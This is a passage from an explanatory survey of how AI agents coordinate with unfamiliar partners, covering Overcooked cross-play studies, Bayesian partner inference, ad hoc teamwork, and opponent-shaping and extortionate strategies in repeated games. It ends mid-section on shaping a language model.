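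These figures probably show the new method at its best, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each task. They also left out a fifth kitchen, where most methods already do well in cross-play. Some of the older methods in their comparison had even smaller gaps but lower scores. In Counter Circuit, one of them earned 87 with its own copy and 83 with other runs. State blocking earned about twice as much with other runs.

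Training in many different kitchens also helps, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested it might, but it doesn't remove conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained self-play agents on a wide variety of layouts and then examined their behaviour in Coordination Ring. When holding an onion in the same corner, some agents tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way earned only about half as much with new partners in new layouts as agents that had also trained with a variety of partners.

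It is easier to rank agents from later tests with people than to put a single figure on the gap. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, in which only one of four agents scored significantly above 3.25, the average people reached with an expert human partner. That agent had trained with partners chosen for their different conventions. Fewer than half of the 5,000 situations it encountered with people pointed clearly to any one of those conventions, so a designer could not have solved the problem by finding and copying the human convention.

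Kang and colleagues had 40 people play one-minute games without knowing which method had produced their partner. State blocking came first in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth cooperation. Scores were generally lower with people than between agents, which the researchers attribute to participants' varying experience with the game.

Zhang and colleagues tested six methods with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Their agent, which had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, had the highest average score, although it had never trained in either of the two used in the test. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The test did not include an agent trained by self-play in a single kitchen, so it doesn't show how much such an agent's score would drop with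 human partners. Each of these two studies found its own method best and didn't test the other's, so we can't tell from them which method works better with a human partner.

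## Working out who the partner is during play

People who played a cooking game with Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents learned their partner's habits during the game and worked around them. A program can do something similar. It needs one or more hypotheses about how the partner behaves, a way to compare them with what the partner does, and a rule for choosing a move based on the result.

### Counting past moves

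The simplest method is fictitious play, Brown's procedure for finding equilibria, which can also be used with a real partner. The player treats the shares of the partner's past moves as fixed probabilities and chooses the best response to them. Suppose a partner in rock-paper-scissors has thrown rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. Paper then scores an average of 0.3 per throw, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so the player throws paper.

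Fictitious play works if the partner has fixed habits, but tit for tat responds to the other player's moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to any fixed probability of cooperating, so a fictitious player always defects. Tit for tat copies those defections, so the fictitious player does as badly as the constantly defecting learner described earlier, even though its estimate of how often tit for tat cooperates becomes accurate. Counting the partner's replies to cooperation separately from its replies to defection would show that the partner's moves depend on the player's, but the player would have to cooperate sometimes to see how the partner replies to cooperation.

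Two players who both use fictitious play can also fail to coordinate forever. Suppose two drivers meet every day in the driving game. The first starts out believing that the second is slightly more likely to go left, and the second believes that the first is slightly more likely to go right. On the first day, the first driver therefore goes left and the second goes right. This one observation outweighs each driver's initial belief, so both switch sides and fail to coordinate again, and they keep switching every day. Each sees the other go left half the time, which matches the equilibrium in which both toss a coin. But they get nothing, whereas two drivers who really tossed coins would average 1/2 per meeting.

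### Weighing several hypotheses

A player with several hypotheses can use Bayes' rule to decide how much to believe each one. A *type* is a complete hypothesis about the partner, specific enough to give a probability for its next move after any history. The player starts with a *prior*, a probability for each type, and updates it after watching the partner:

P(type | history) = P(type) · L(history | type) / Σ P(type′) · L(history | type′)

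The sum runs over all types on the player's list. L is the probability that a partner of a given type would have made the partner's observed moves, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual moves.

For example, suppose one type of partner cooperates with probability 0.9 after the player cooperates, and another does so with probability 0.2. The player thinks both types equally likely and has just cooperated. If the partner cooperates, the probability of the first type rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. A second cooperative reply raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04), or about 0.95. If the partner then defects, the probability falls to about 0.72. Each cooperative reply multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 4.5, and each defection divides them by 8.

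Fictitious play is a special case of Bayesian updating over a list of possible partners. The list contains every partner who chooses each action with a fixed probability. If the player starts with an even prior over that list, then after enough moves, the predicted probability of each action is almost exactly the share of past moves in which the partner chose it.

The player must also decide how to act on these probabilities. Suppose that both types defect forever once the player defects, and that w is 0.9. The player has cooperated once and hasn't yet seen the reply. From here, permanent cooperation earns 27 with the first type and 6 with the second, while permanent defection earns 13.6 and 10.8. If the two types are equally likely, cooperation earns 16.5 on average and defection earns 12.2.

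Another plan is to cooperate for one more round, see how the partner replied to the first cooperation, and then cooperate forever if the partner cooperated and defect forever if not. This plan earns 17.6, compared with 18.9 for a player who knew the type from the start. The test is worthwhile even when the first type is unlikely, because the plan beats permanent defection if that type has a probability of at least about 0.10, while permanent cooperation does so only if the probability is at least 0.26.

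### Where the inference fails

The posterior compares the types on the list only with one another. Suppose the partner actually cooperates half the time after cooperation, so neither type fits. After four cooperations and four defections, the probability of the first type falls to 0.09, and after ten of each, to 0.003. The player is then almost certain that the partner is the second type, so it defects. If the actual partner also never forgives, permanent cooperation would earn 15 and permanent defection 12.

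A separate check can catch this mistake. A partner of the second type would cooperate ten or more times out of 20 only about once in 400 cases, so the player has good reason to doubt the whole list. But the check doesn't show what to add to the list.

Types that allow no exceptions cause a related problem. If a type says that the partner will certainly cooperate and the partner defects once, the type's probability drops to zero and can never recover, even if the defection was a mistake or the partner later changes its strategy or goals. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) replaces the product in L with a weighted sum in which recent moves count more. In simulations with a partner who changed type every 10 to 20 steps, this version did as well as one that always knew the partner's current type.

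The drawback of the sum is that it limits how certain the player can become. In the example above, the first type's probability can never exceed 0.82, because every cooperative reply adds 0.9 to that type's score and 0.2 to the other's. A player with a steady partner would do better with the product.

Updating also can't distinguish types while they act alike, as always cooperate and grim trigger do until the player defects. This doesn't matter if the same response works best against both types, as it does for tit for tat and grim trigger when the player intends to cooperate. If the best responses differ, the player has to try an action that the types react to differently. That can do lasting damage, because a partner playing grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

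### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied endlessly repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses a strategy that maximises its expected long-run payoff. Their theorem requires each prior to contain "a grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If this holds, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play comes to look like a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

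The simplest case that shows why the player's predictions become accurate is a partner whose strategy doesn't randomise. Suppose the player's prior gives that strategy a probability of 1/100. Each time the partner makes a move that the player thought no more than 50 per cent likely, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the true strategy. That probability never falls, because the partner's moves always match the true strategy. It can double six times, to 64/100, but a seventh doubling would take it above 1, so such moves can surprise the player at most six times in the whole game. The theorem doesn't limit when those surprises can come.

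The theorem covers only the moves that the players actually make. A player who always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner may predict every move correctly without learning how the partner would respond to a defection. If the player's list of possible types includes both always cooperate and grim trigger, the two can remain indistinguishable. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore go too far in concluding from the theorem that their method will eventually identify the partner's type if it is on the list.

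The equilibrium can also be a bad one. If two players are each nearly sure that the other always defects, both defect and earn 1 a round, even though their predictions are correct and their priors more than satisfy the grain-of-truth condition.

### Nachbar's objection

The economist John Nachbar argued in 1997 that the condition on priors is hard to combine with optimal play. In a large class of repeated games, if players' priors are broad enough for them to learn a varied set of strategies, the best responses to those priors tend to lie outside that set.

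Suppose two players repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors. Each has a list of non-random strategies the other might be using, and plays a non-random strategy that is a best response to its prior over that list. If each player's strategy were on the other's list, both players would eventually predict each other's throws and win almost every round. They can't both win, so at least one must be using a strategy the other has ruled out. If the other player adds that strategy to its list, its beliefs change and so does its best response, which may then be missing from the first player's list.

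The players can avoid this problem if each expects the other to throw at random. Every throw is then a best response, so both can throw at random, which confirms what they expected. But giving them this expectation at the start assumes the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain.

Learning can succeed without a grain of truth, although *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a forum post on a related problem, calls the requirement very strict and warns that learning fails without it. For example, suppose a fictitious player starts with a uniform prior over the probability that its partner goes left, and the true probability is 0.6. The prior gives zero probability to exactly 0.6, but the player's predictions still become accurate because the prior covers values close to 0.6.

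Nachbar's argument matters most when the partner reasons in the same way as the agent. If a designer knows that the partner will come from a fixed library of programs, listing them all is a practical problem rather than a paradox.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, asked researchers to build agents that can cooperate with many kinds of unfamiliar teammate when nobody can develop a team strategy in advance. They called these *ad hoc team* settings and contrasted them with ordinary teamwork, in which people practise together and robots are given a shared language or protocol. The designer of an ad hoc team agent controls only that agent, and other people have programmed the rest. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, use much the same definition.

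An ad hoc agent can't assume that its teammates' designers have thought about the problem at all. Other-play addresses a different problem, in which both designers face the same task and can follow the same recommendation.

*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes two common approaches. In one, the agent infers the teammate's type, as above. In the other, it compares the new teammate's behaviour with its own past experience to choose the best actions.

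Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), belongs to the first group. A designer supplies the list of types as small programs. At each step, HBA updates the probability of each type and uses each program to forecast the partner's reactions to possible plans. It then averages the resulting payoffs over the types and takes the action with the highest average. Because the types respond to history, HBA can account for how its own moves will affect the partner.

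Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in *level-based foraging*, where players on a grid collect food and may need to combine their strength to lift it. HBA's list had four types, each following a rule such as "go to the nearest food you can see" with unlimited sight. The two teammates instead followed such rules with limited sight or used one of two learning algorithms, and some kept changing type. HBA completed 83 per cent of games, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for three learning algorithms. With the weighted sum, it also earned more than three times their payoff per step in completed games.

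No listed type was exactly right, so the result shows that HBA can tolerate some error. But this is a mild test of a missing type, because sight ranged from five to nine squares on a ten-by-ten grid and many teammates therefore behaved much like listed types. Six people who played the same games completed all of them, and the best of them was more efficient than a version of HBA that knew its teammates' true types.

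The researchers also tested HBA at a public science exhibition with 427 visitors, of whom 186 played the prisoner's dilemma and 241 played rock-paper-scissors. Each visitor played two 20-round matches, one against HBA and one against an algorithm that learned from action frequencies, without knowing which was which.

HBA's average payoff was statistically indistinguishable from the other algorithm's in both games, but the play differed. In over 28 per cent of prisoner's dilemma matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other algorithm. The visitors benefited from this, and the two players' combined payoff was higher. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA's winning rate was 54 per cent and the other algorithm's was 44 per cent, but as in the computer tournaments, a higher winning rate did not mean a higher payoff.

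According to HBA's estimates, visitors changed type about every five rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and every two or three in rock-paper-scissors. Some of these changes may be estimation errors, since HBA was set to count only the last six moves and a single odd move could change the leading type.

### Generating teammates to train with

Writing teammate types by hand gets harder as tasks become more complex. Many researchers now generate a population of teammates automatically and train an agent to cooperate with all of them. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, describes several ways to make the population diverse.

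Strouse and colleagues proposed *fictitious co-play* in 2021. It trains teammates in separate runs from different random starting points, which provides different conventions, and keeps copies saved partway through training as weaker players. Unlike fictitious play, the method doesn't count past moves. The agent trains with this fixed population, whose variety depends on what the separate runs happen to find.

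*Best-response diversity* looks for teammates that need different partners. It trains a best response to each teammate, then rewards high scores for matched pairs (a teammate with its own best response) and low scores for mismatched pairs (a teammate with another's best response). In the driving game, if one teammate drives on the left and the other on the right, matched pairs score 1 and mismatched pairs score 0. If both drive on the left, every pair scores 1, so the second teammate adds nothing.

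Teammates can meet this objective through sabotage. A driver might flash its lights and then drive off the road unless the other driver flashes back. Mismatched pairs would score very low, but an agent would learn little from training with such a driver. CoMeDi, the method tested with 25 people in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, discourages sabotage by also training each teammate to cooperate in situations that arise when conventions are partly mismatched.

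*ROTATE* generates teammates that target the agent's weaknesses. It repeatedly looks for a teammate with whom the agent falls furthest short of a best response, then trains the agent with all the teammates found so far. To reduce sabotage by these teammates, it measures the shortfall from each situation in the game, not just from the start.

In all these methods, the trained agent is not told which teammate it has during play. Some methods use a network with memory, which can adjust to the teammate without an explicit model. Others, such as LIAM and MeLIBA, learn a compact summary of the teammate from the interaction so far and choose actions partly based on that summary.

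*JaxAHT* compares these approaches in two foraging tasks, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi, after trying up to 140 settings for each method in each task. No method was best in every task, but *ROTATE*, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi did best overall, and each led in at least one. Fictitious co-play did well even though its limitations had motivated some of the newer methods. The paper suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing effort less carefully.

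Explicit models of the teammate helped mainly in Overcooked. MeLIBA clearly beat the agent without such a model in both kitchens, but all three agents did about equally well in foraging, and both modelling methods did markedly worse in Hanabi. The paper attributes this to cooks having to take complementary roles, which makes the right response depend heavily on what the teammate is doing. That is plausible, but two kitchens are not much evidence for it.

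The study also found that some agents trained with varied teammates earned more with a particular teammate than a program trained with that teammate alone, which was supposed to be the best response to it. Estimates of how far an agent falls short of the best response are therefore sometimes too low, which affects methods such as *ROTATE* that use these estimates to choose teammates.

### Inferring the partner from a long record

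A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, can take a whole record of past play as input and change its behaviour without changing its internal settings. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, researchers train such networks to improve as the record grows. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these networks can adapt to new teammates in Overcooked V2.

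One of the networks, Algorithm Distillation, learned to imitate records of other programs improving from random play to skilled play. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learned to predict what an expert would do. A third, AMAGO, trained on the same data to maximise reward. The training data came from play with 80 teammates that had learned by trial and error. The test teammates followed hand-written rules, and each kept the same strategy for 100 episodes. The average scores were:

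| | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New teammates, familiar kitchens** | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| **New teammates, new kitchens** | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

These averages somewhat understate how well the first two networks did in familiar kitchens. Both matched or beat random moves in five of the six kitchens, but in the sixth they averaged −7.9 and −15.9 while random moves scored 0. Without that kitchen, the averages would be 11.3, 12.0 and 8.9.

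Many of the scores also reflect the teammate more than the learner. An agent making random moves scored between 35 and 40 in four of the familiar kitchens when paired with the most self-sufficient kind of teammate, because the teammate did nearly all the work. Both networks scored 0 in those kitchens with the least self-sufficient kind, which is a weakness only if a better agent could have scored more. *JaxAHT* addresses this by dividing each score by an estimate of the best possible score with that teammate.

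The stronger evidence against adaptation is that scores stayed flat from the first episodes to the last in almost every pairing. Networks that were larger, had longer records or received the teammate's actions as input did not adapt consistently better. Jing and colleagues conclude that the networks follow a fixed average strategy and don't identify the teammate. In-context inference can lead to cooperation between learners in other games, so this finding is limited to these networks and this test, in which every teammate was of a kind not seen in training.

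### Estimating what the partner can do

A list of types can also describe what the partner is able to do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a robot to carry. The person may prefer that arrangement or may be unable to lift the object. If the person can't lift it, the robot should remember that limitation in every later task.

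In one simulated household, a robot's partner has or lacks each of 20 abilities, which makes about a million possible combinations. After each task, the robot draws 500 of these at random, simulates how the two would have done the task under each, and keeps the combinations whose simulations resemble what happened. It then infers that the partner has every ability that appears in more than half of the combinations kept so far.

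The estimates of the partner's abilities were almost perfect within five tasks. With a partner that lacked only a few abilities, the share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75 per cent to below 30 per cent. With a more limited partner, it fell below 5 per cent. The simulated partner planned with a known set of costs that left little choice about how to do a task, so its behaviour revealed its abilities unusually clearly.

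Overcooked allows more choice of plan. After five tasks, the robot was wrong about 18 to 20 per cent of the partner's ten abilities, and it assigned the partner far fewer impossible actions. But two of the three kinds of partner still had to correct the robot's actions about as often as before, and the third only slightly less often. Two cooks who know what each other can do may still choose different plans that work equally well.

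The researchers then recorded 225 games by 15 people whose abilities the game restricted in one of three ways. The original method often found no simulation that resembled what the person had done, and its error rates were 49, 75 and 46 per cent. A revised version simulated up to 50 plans for each combination of abilities and kept the combination if any of them came close to the person's actions. This reduced the error rates to 29, 39 and 27 per cent.

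The revision is a clear improvement, but the estimates may still have little practical value. People in the first and third groups lacked three of the ten abilities, so a robot that assumed they could do everything would have had an error rate of 30 per cent, nearly the same as the revised method's. The test also used recorded games, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would have helped anyone cook.

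### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models are trained on text about many kinds of people and games, and they can talk to a partner as well as watch it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) uses collaboration between models to test whether they have learned ad hoc teamwork without being trained for it. The models share no training or agreed protocol and must adjust to each other in ordinary language.

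Results from simple repeated games suggest that predicting a partner and responding well to it are separate skills. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025), GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes with a partner who alternated between the two options. GPT-4 could predict the alternation when asked, but it kept choosing its own preferred option. It coordinated better when asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected just once.

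GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments used later models, and only the Gemini model adjusted well when matches were likely to be short. But both models knew the probability that a match would end, so the difference between them reflects their responses to short matches as well as to their partners. A cleaner test would change only the partner and compare each model's score with that of the best response to that partner.

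## Partners that learn from what one does

When a partner is learning, a player sometimes does better by accepting a lower payoff now to influence what the partner learns. The best reply to a learner can therefore differ from the best reply to its current behaviour.

### Teaching by example

The game from Shoham and colleagues that appeared earlier shows how this works:

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
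|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Whatever the partner plays, the row player earns 1 more from Down than from Up. But the row player earns 2 more when the partner plays Right, and the partner prefers Right only if it expects Up. By playing Up, the row player therefore gives up 1 but can gain 2 if the partner comes to expect it.

Suppose the partner starts with left and from then on plays the best response to the row player's previous move. With w = 0.9, a steady Down earns 2 a round, or 20 in total. A steady Up earns 1 in the first round and 3 in every later one, or 28 in total. Teaching the partner to play right is worthwhile whenever w is above one half. Once the partner has switched to right, the row player could earn 4 by playing Down, but the partner would then go back to left, and the row player would have to play Up for 1 to make it return to right.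 Alternating between Down and Up averages 2.5 a round, so the row player does better to keep playing Up.

The row player needs a different plan against a partner who uses fictitious play, which responds to the whole record of past moves. This partner prefers Right as long as Up makes up more than a third of the record. The row player can therefore play Down almost two-thirds of the time and average nearly 3.67 a round, the most anyone can earn from this partner in the long run. But this partner also takes longer to respond to a change in play. After 20 rounds of Down, the row player has to play Up 11 times before the partner switches to Right.

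If the partner always plays left, teaching has no benefit and Down is best. The row player should treat each of the three partners differently, even if all three currently play left.

### Playing against a known learning rule

The figure of 3.67 is the game's *Stackelberg value* for the row player, which is the most a player can get by committing to a possibly random strategy that the partner knows and best-responds to. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies what a player can earn if it knows the partner's payoffs and exact learning rule.

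One common rule is *multiplicative weights*. The learner adds up what each of its actions would have earned so far and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × total). The learning rate η sets how strongly these totals affect its choice.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The player wins 1 from the learner if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Neither should be able to gain on average, but a player who knows the learner's rule can do so:

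1. The learner begins at even odds, and the player shows tails.
2. Heads would have won that round for the learner, so it now leans slightly towards heads. The player shows heads and matches more than half the time.
3. The two rounds cancel out in the learner's record, so it returns to even odds and the player repeats the pattern.

The player gains about η/2 a round, or 50 points over 1,000 rounds when η is 0.1. The learner can limit this loss by choosing η well. Assos and colleagues prove bounds which imply that, in a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, a learner with m actions loses at most ln(m)/η + ηT/2 over T rounds beyond the game's normal value. For 1,000 rounds of matching pennies with η at 0.037, this is at most about 37 points, a small loss even against a player who can predict the learner perfectly.

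Losses can be much larger in other games. Assos and colleagues cite work by Braverman and others showing that a seller in a repeated auction can take almost the whole value of the trade from a buyer who uses a standard learning algorithm. Deng and others found games in which a player can beat its Stackelberg value by an amount that grows with the number of rounds. This is possible against any learner that favours whichever action would have done best so far, including fictitious play and multiplicative weights, but not against learners with *no swap regret*. In the long run, such learners would gain almost nothing by replacing one of their actions with another every time they used it.

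Computing the best plan can be hard even for a player who fully knows the partner's rule. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within any chosen percentage of the best total against fictitious play. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, since it would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. But the proof depends on distinguishing a total of T points from a total of T − 1, so it leaves open whether a player could quickly find a plan that loses only a negligible amount per round.

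### Zero-determinant strategies

Some players can influence a learner without knowing its learning rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied an endless game in which all rounds count equally. They found strategies that force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does.

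A strategy that looks back one round consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both players cooperated, p₂ after only the player did, p₃ after only the partner did, and p₄ after both defected. Suppose there are numbers α, β and γ for which

- p₁ − 1 = αR + βR + γ
- p₂ − 1 = αS + βT + γ
- p₃ = αT + βS + γ
- p₄ = αP + βP + γ

Then the player's average payoff s₁ and the partner's average payoff s₂ must satisfy

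αs₁ + βs₂ + γ = 0

Press and Dyson prove this by showing that a determinant is zero, so they call these *zero-determinant strategies*. A shorter proof uses the fact that each left-hand side is the change in the player's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. For example, if a player has just cooperated and now cooperates with probability p₁, the change is p₁ − 1. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. The right-hand sides average αs₁ + βs₂ + γ, so this expression must also be zero.

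With the usual payoffs, the probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the partner an average of exactly 2, whatever the partner does. A player can fix the partner's average anywhere from 1 to 3 in this way, but it can't fix its own. Press and Dyson point out that the player could also adjust the partner's score slowly over time to reward any habit the player chooses, such as some arbitrary pattern in the partner's last 1,000 moves.

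### Extortion

An *extortionate* strategy enforces the relation

s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P), with χ greater than 1

Both players' gains over mutual defection then rise and fall together, but the player's gain is always χ times the partner's. One strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. These are its results against partners who cooperate at a fixed rate:

| Partner cooperates | Never | 25% | 50% | 75% | Always |
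|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner's average** | 1.00 | 1.83 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| **Partner's average** | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.91 |

Against an extortioner, a partner who cares only about its own payoff does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner then gets nearly twice as much as the partner. The extortioner doesn't need to watch the partner learn, because the partner has a reason to keep cooperating more each time doing so raises its own score. The extortioner's score rises faster than the partner's as this happens.

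Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with χ = 5 against a partner that began by always defecting and made small changes that raised its score. They ran this with ten versions of the partner, which differed in which kinds of change they made most easily. All ten ended up at the extortioner's best possible result, where the extortioner scores 3.94 and the partner 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. There is also a limit to how high χ can usefully be set, because as χ grows, the most the partner can earn falls towards 1 and it gains little by cooperating.

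Two extortioners gain nothing over mutual defection when they play each other. If both use χ = 3, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Sooner or later they both defect in the same round, and since neither cooperates after that, they keep defecting and average 1. Tit for tat forces equal scores, so it also holds an extortioner to 1, but it earns only 1 itself.

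A partner may also refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, where one person proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might give way. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that fit this argument. In long games where people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given.

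### When the extortioner is the one that adapts

An extortioner gains its advantage by keeping its strategy fixed while its partner adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse these roles by looking for fixed strategies, which they call *unbending*, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands.

A generous zero-determinant strategy, for example, can keep its own shortfall from the cooperative payoff of 3 at twice the extortioner's. Against this partner, an extortioner with χ = 3 averages 2.2 and the partner averages 1.4. Lowering χ to 2 raises these averages to 2.33 and 1.67, and both approach 3 as χ approaches 1. An extortioner that adjusts χ to raise its own score therefore ends up demanding an equal split. The partner scores poorly in the meantime, and keeping its strategy fixed achieves nothing if the extortioner never adjusts.

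Extortion also does badly in large populations, where extortioners meet one another more often. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that it spreads in a population of two, because an extortioner only has to outscore one other player. In large populations it is only temporary, but it can lead to cooperation through an indirect invasion like those described earlier, because extortioners do as well as constant defectors in a population of defectors. When Hilbe and colleagues excluded extortionate strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

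### Adding the partner's learning to one's own

Programs that learn by *gradient ascent* repeatedly adjust their settings by a small step in the direction that raises their expected payoff fastest. A *naive learner* calculates this direction as though its partner were not learning. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. *Opponent shaping* methods take the partner's learning into account in order to avoid such results.

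Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), in 2018. The teaching game shows what it adds. Let x be the probability that the row player plays Up and y the probability that the partner plays right. Their expected payoffs are

V₁ = 2 − x + 2y and V₂ = 1 − x − y + 3xy

A naive row player asks how V₁ changes with x while y stays the same. The answer is −1, so it plays Up less and less. LOLA also works out how x affects the partner's next learning step:

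1. The partner changes y by η times the slope of its own payoff, which is η(3x − 1).
2. Raising x by a small amount therefore makes the partner's step larger by 3η times that amount.
3. Each unit of y is worth 2 to the row player, so this effect adds 2 × 3η, or 6η, to the slope.

In general, LOLA follows

∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)

where the second term is the addition. In this game the total is −1 + 6η, so a LOLA learner moves towards Up if the partner's step size η is above 1/6, and towards Down if it is below.

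That threshold also shows that LOLA is short-sighted. Suppose η is 0.1 and the partner starts by always playing left. LOLA plays Up less, because the gain from one learning step by the partner is smaller than the immediate loss from playing Up. But if the row player always plays Up, y rises by 0.2 with each step, and the row player's payoffs are 1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and then 3. After six steps, its total equals that of a steady payoff of 2, and it gains 1 more than that with every further step.

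Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) list other weaknesses of LOLA in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. The method assumes that the player knows the partner's learning rule, and it uses second derivatives, which are hard to estimate accurately from play. Even so, two LOLA learners have arrived at tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner.

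*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022, accounts for longer-term effects by treating a whole series of games as one larger game. The partner updates its strategy after each game, and an outer program chooses the strategy that an inner program will use in the next one. The outer program learns by trial and error to maximise the total payoff over the series, so it can accept losses in early games if they lead to larger gains later.

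M-FOS doesn't need the partner's learning rule or its derivatives, but it does need experience of many series of games in which the partner learns. It also assumes that the partner learns quickly while the shaper changes slowly, which can't hold for both players at once. M-FOS's two-part design is difficult to scale up. A later method, SHAPER, uses a single network whose memory carries over from one game to the next.

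### From inference to extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that learners can come to shape each other without any of these mechanisms. Their programs are small networks that take in the whole history of a game, so they can adapt to a partner during the game as well as through training between games.

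The game is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in place of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program plays half its training games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The program gets no information about which kind of partner it has.

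Weis and colleagues trained programs with two methods. One is A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other, which they developed, trains a network to predict moves and rewards, simulates up to 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that do best in the simulation. Programs trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other in every average over ten training runs. To find out why, the researchers separated the process into three steps.

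- *Inference.* They trained a program only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise its partner during a game and switch to the best response.
- *Extortion.* They froze that program and trained a new one against it. The new program learned to take advantage of the frozen one's willingness to adapt, and got more than an equal share of the payoffs.
- *Cooperation.* They trained two of these extortionate programs against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the game, and further training reinforced the change.

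The last step is consistent with the result that two extortioners earn nothing from each other, because the extortioners in that result never change their rule. Those that Weis and colleagues trained respond to pressure during a game and continue training between games, so each can move the other away from defection.

In the extortion step, programs trained with the researchers' own method earned about 0.9 a round, less than the 1 they could earn from mutual cooperation, which also made cooperation more attractive. Programs trained with A2C earned about 1.25 by extortion. When two of these A2C programs trained together, they began to cooperate, but in some runs they later went back to defecting. The evidence for the third step is therefore weaker with A2C.

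Weis and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the programs needed to work out who their partner was. In one, they told each program at the start of a game whether it faced a learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the fixed strategy's probabilities. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so learners trained only with each other. Both experiments ended in mutual defection. This supports the explanation that programs cooperate because learning to adapt to partners they can't identify in advance makes them open to influence.

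The second of these experiments is harder to interpret for the researchers' own training method. That method normally starts by learning from games between random fixed strategies, but here it started with random sequences of moves instead. This change could partly explain the resulting defection. Programs trained with A2C, which has no such stage, also defected.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, since they also adapt to what they read and train on varied examples. This extrapolates a long way from small networks in a two-action game. In the cooking tests described earlier, networks designed to adapt from a long record mostly failed to adjust to new teammates, so varied training does not always produce the ability to adapt that the explanation depends on.

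### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested opponent shaping on language models. They trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, as the copies played simple games with each other by naming an action each round. One copy, the ordinary learner, saw the previous round and updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of all earlier outcomes and updated only after five games, so its rewards reflected how its play affected the learner's updates.

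After training, each pair played 100 more games. The average payoffs per round were:

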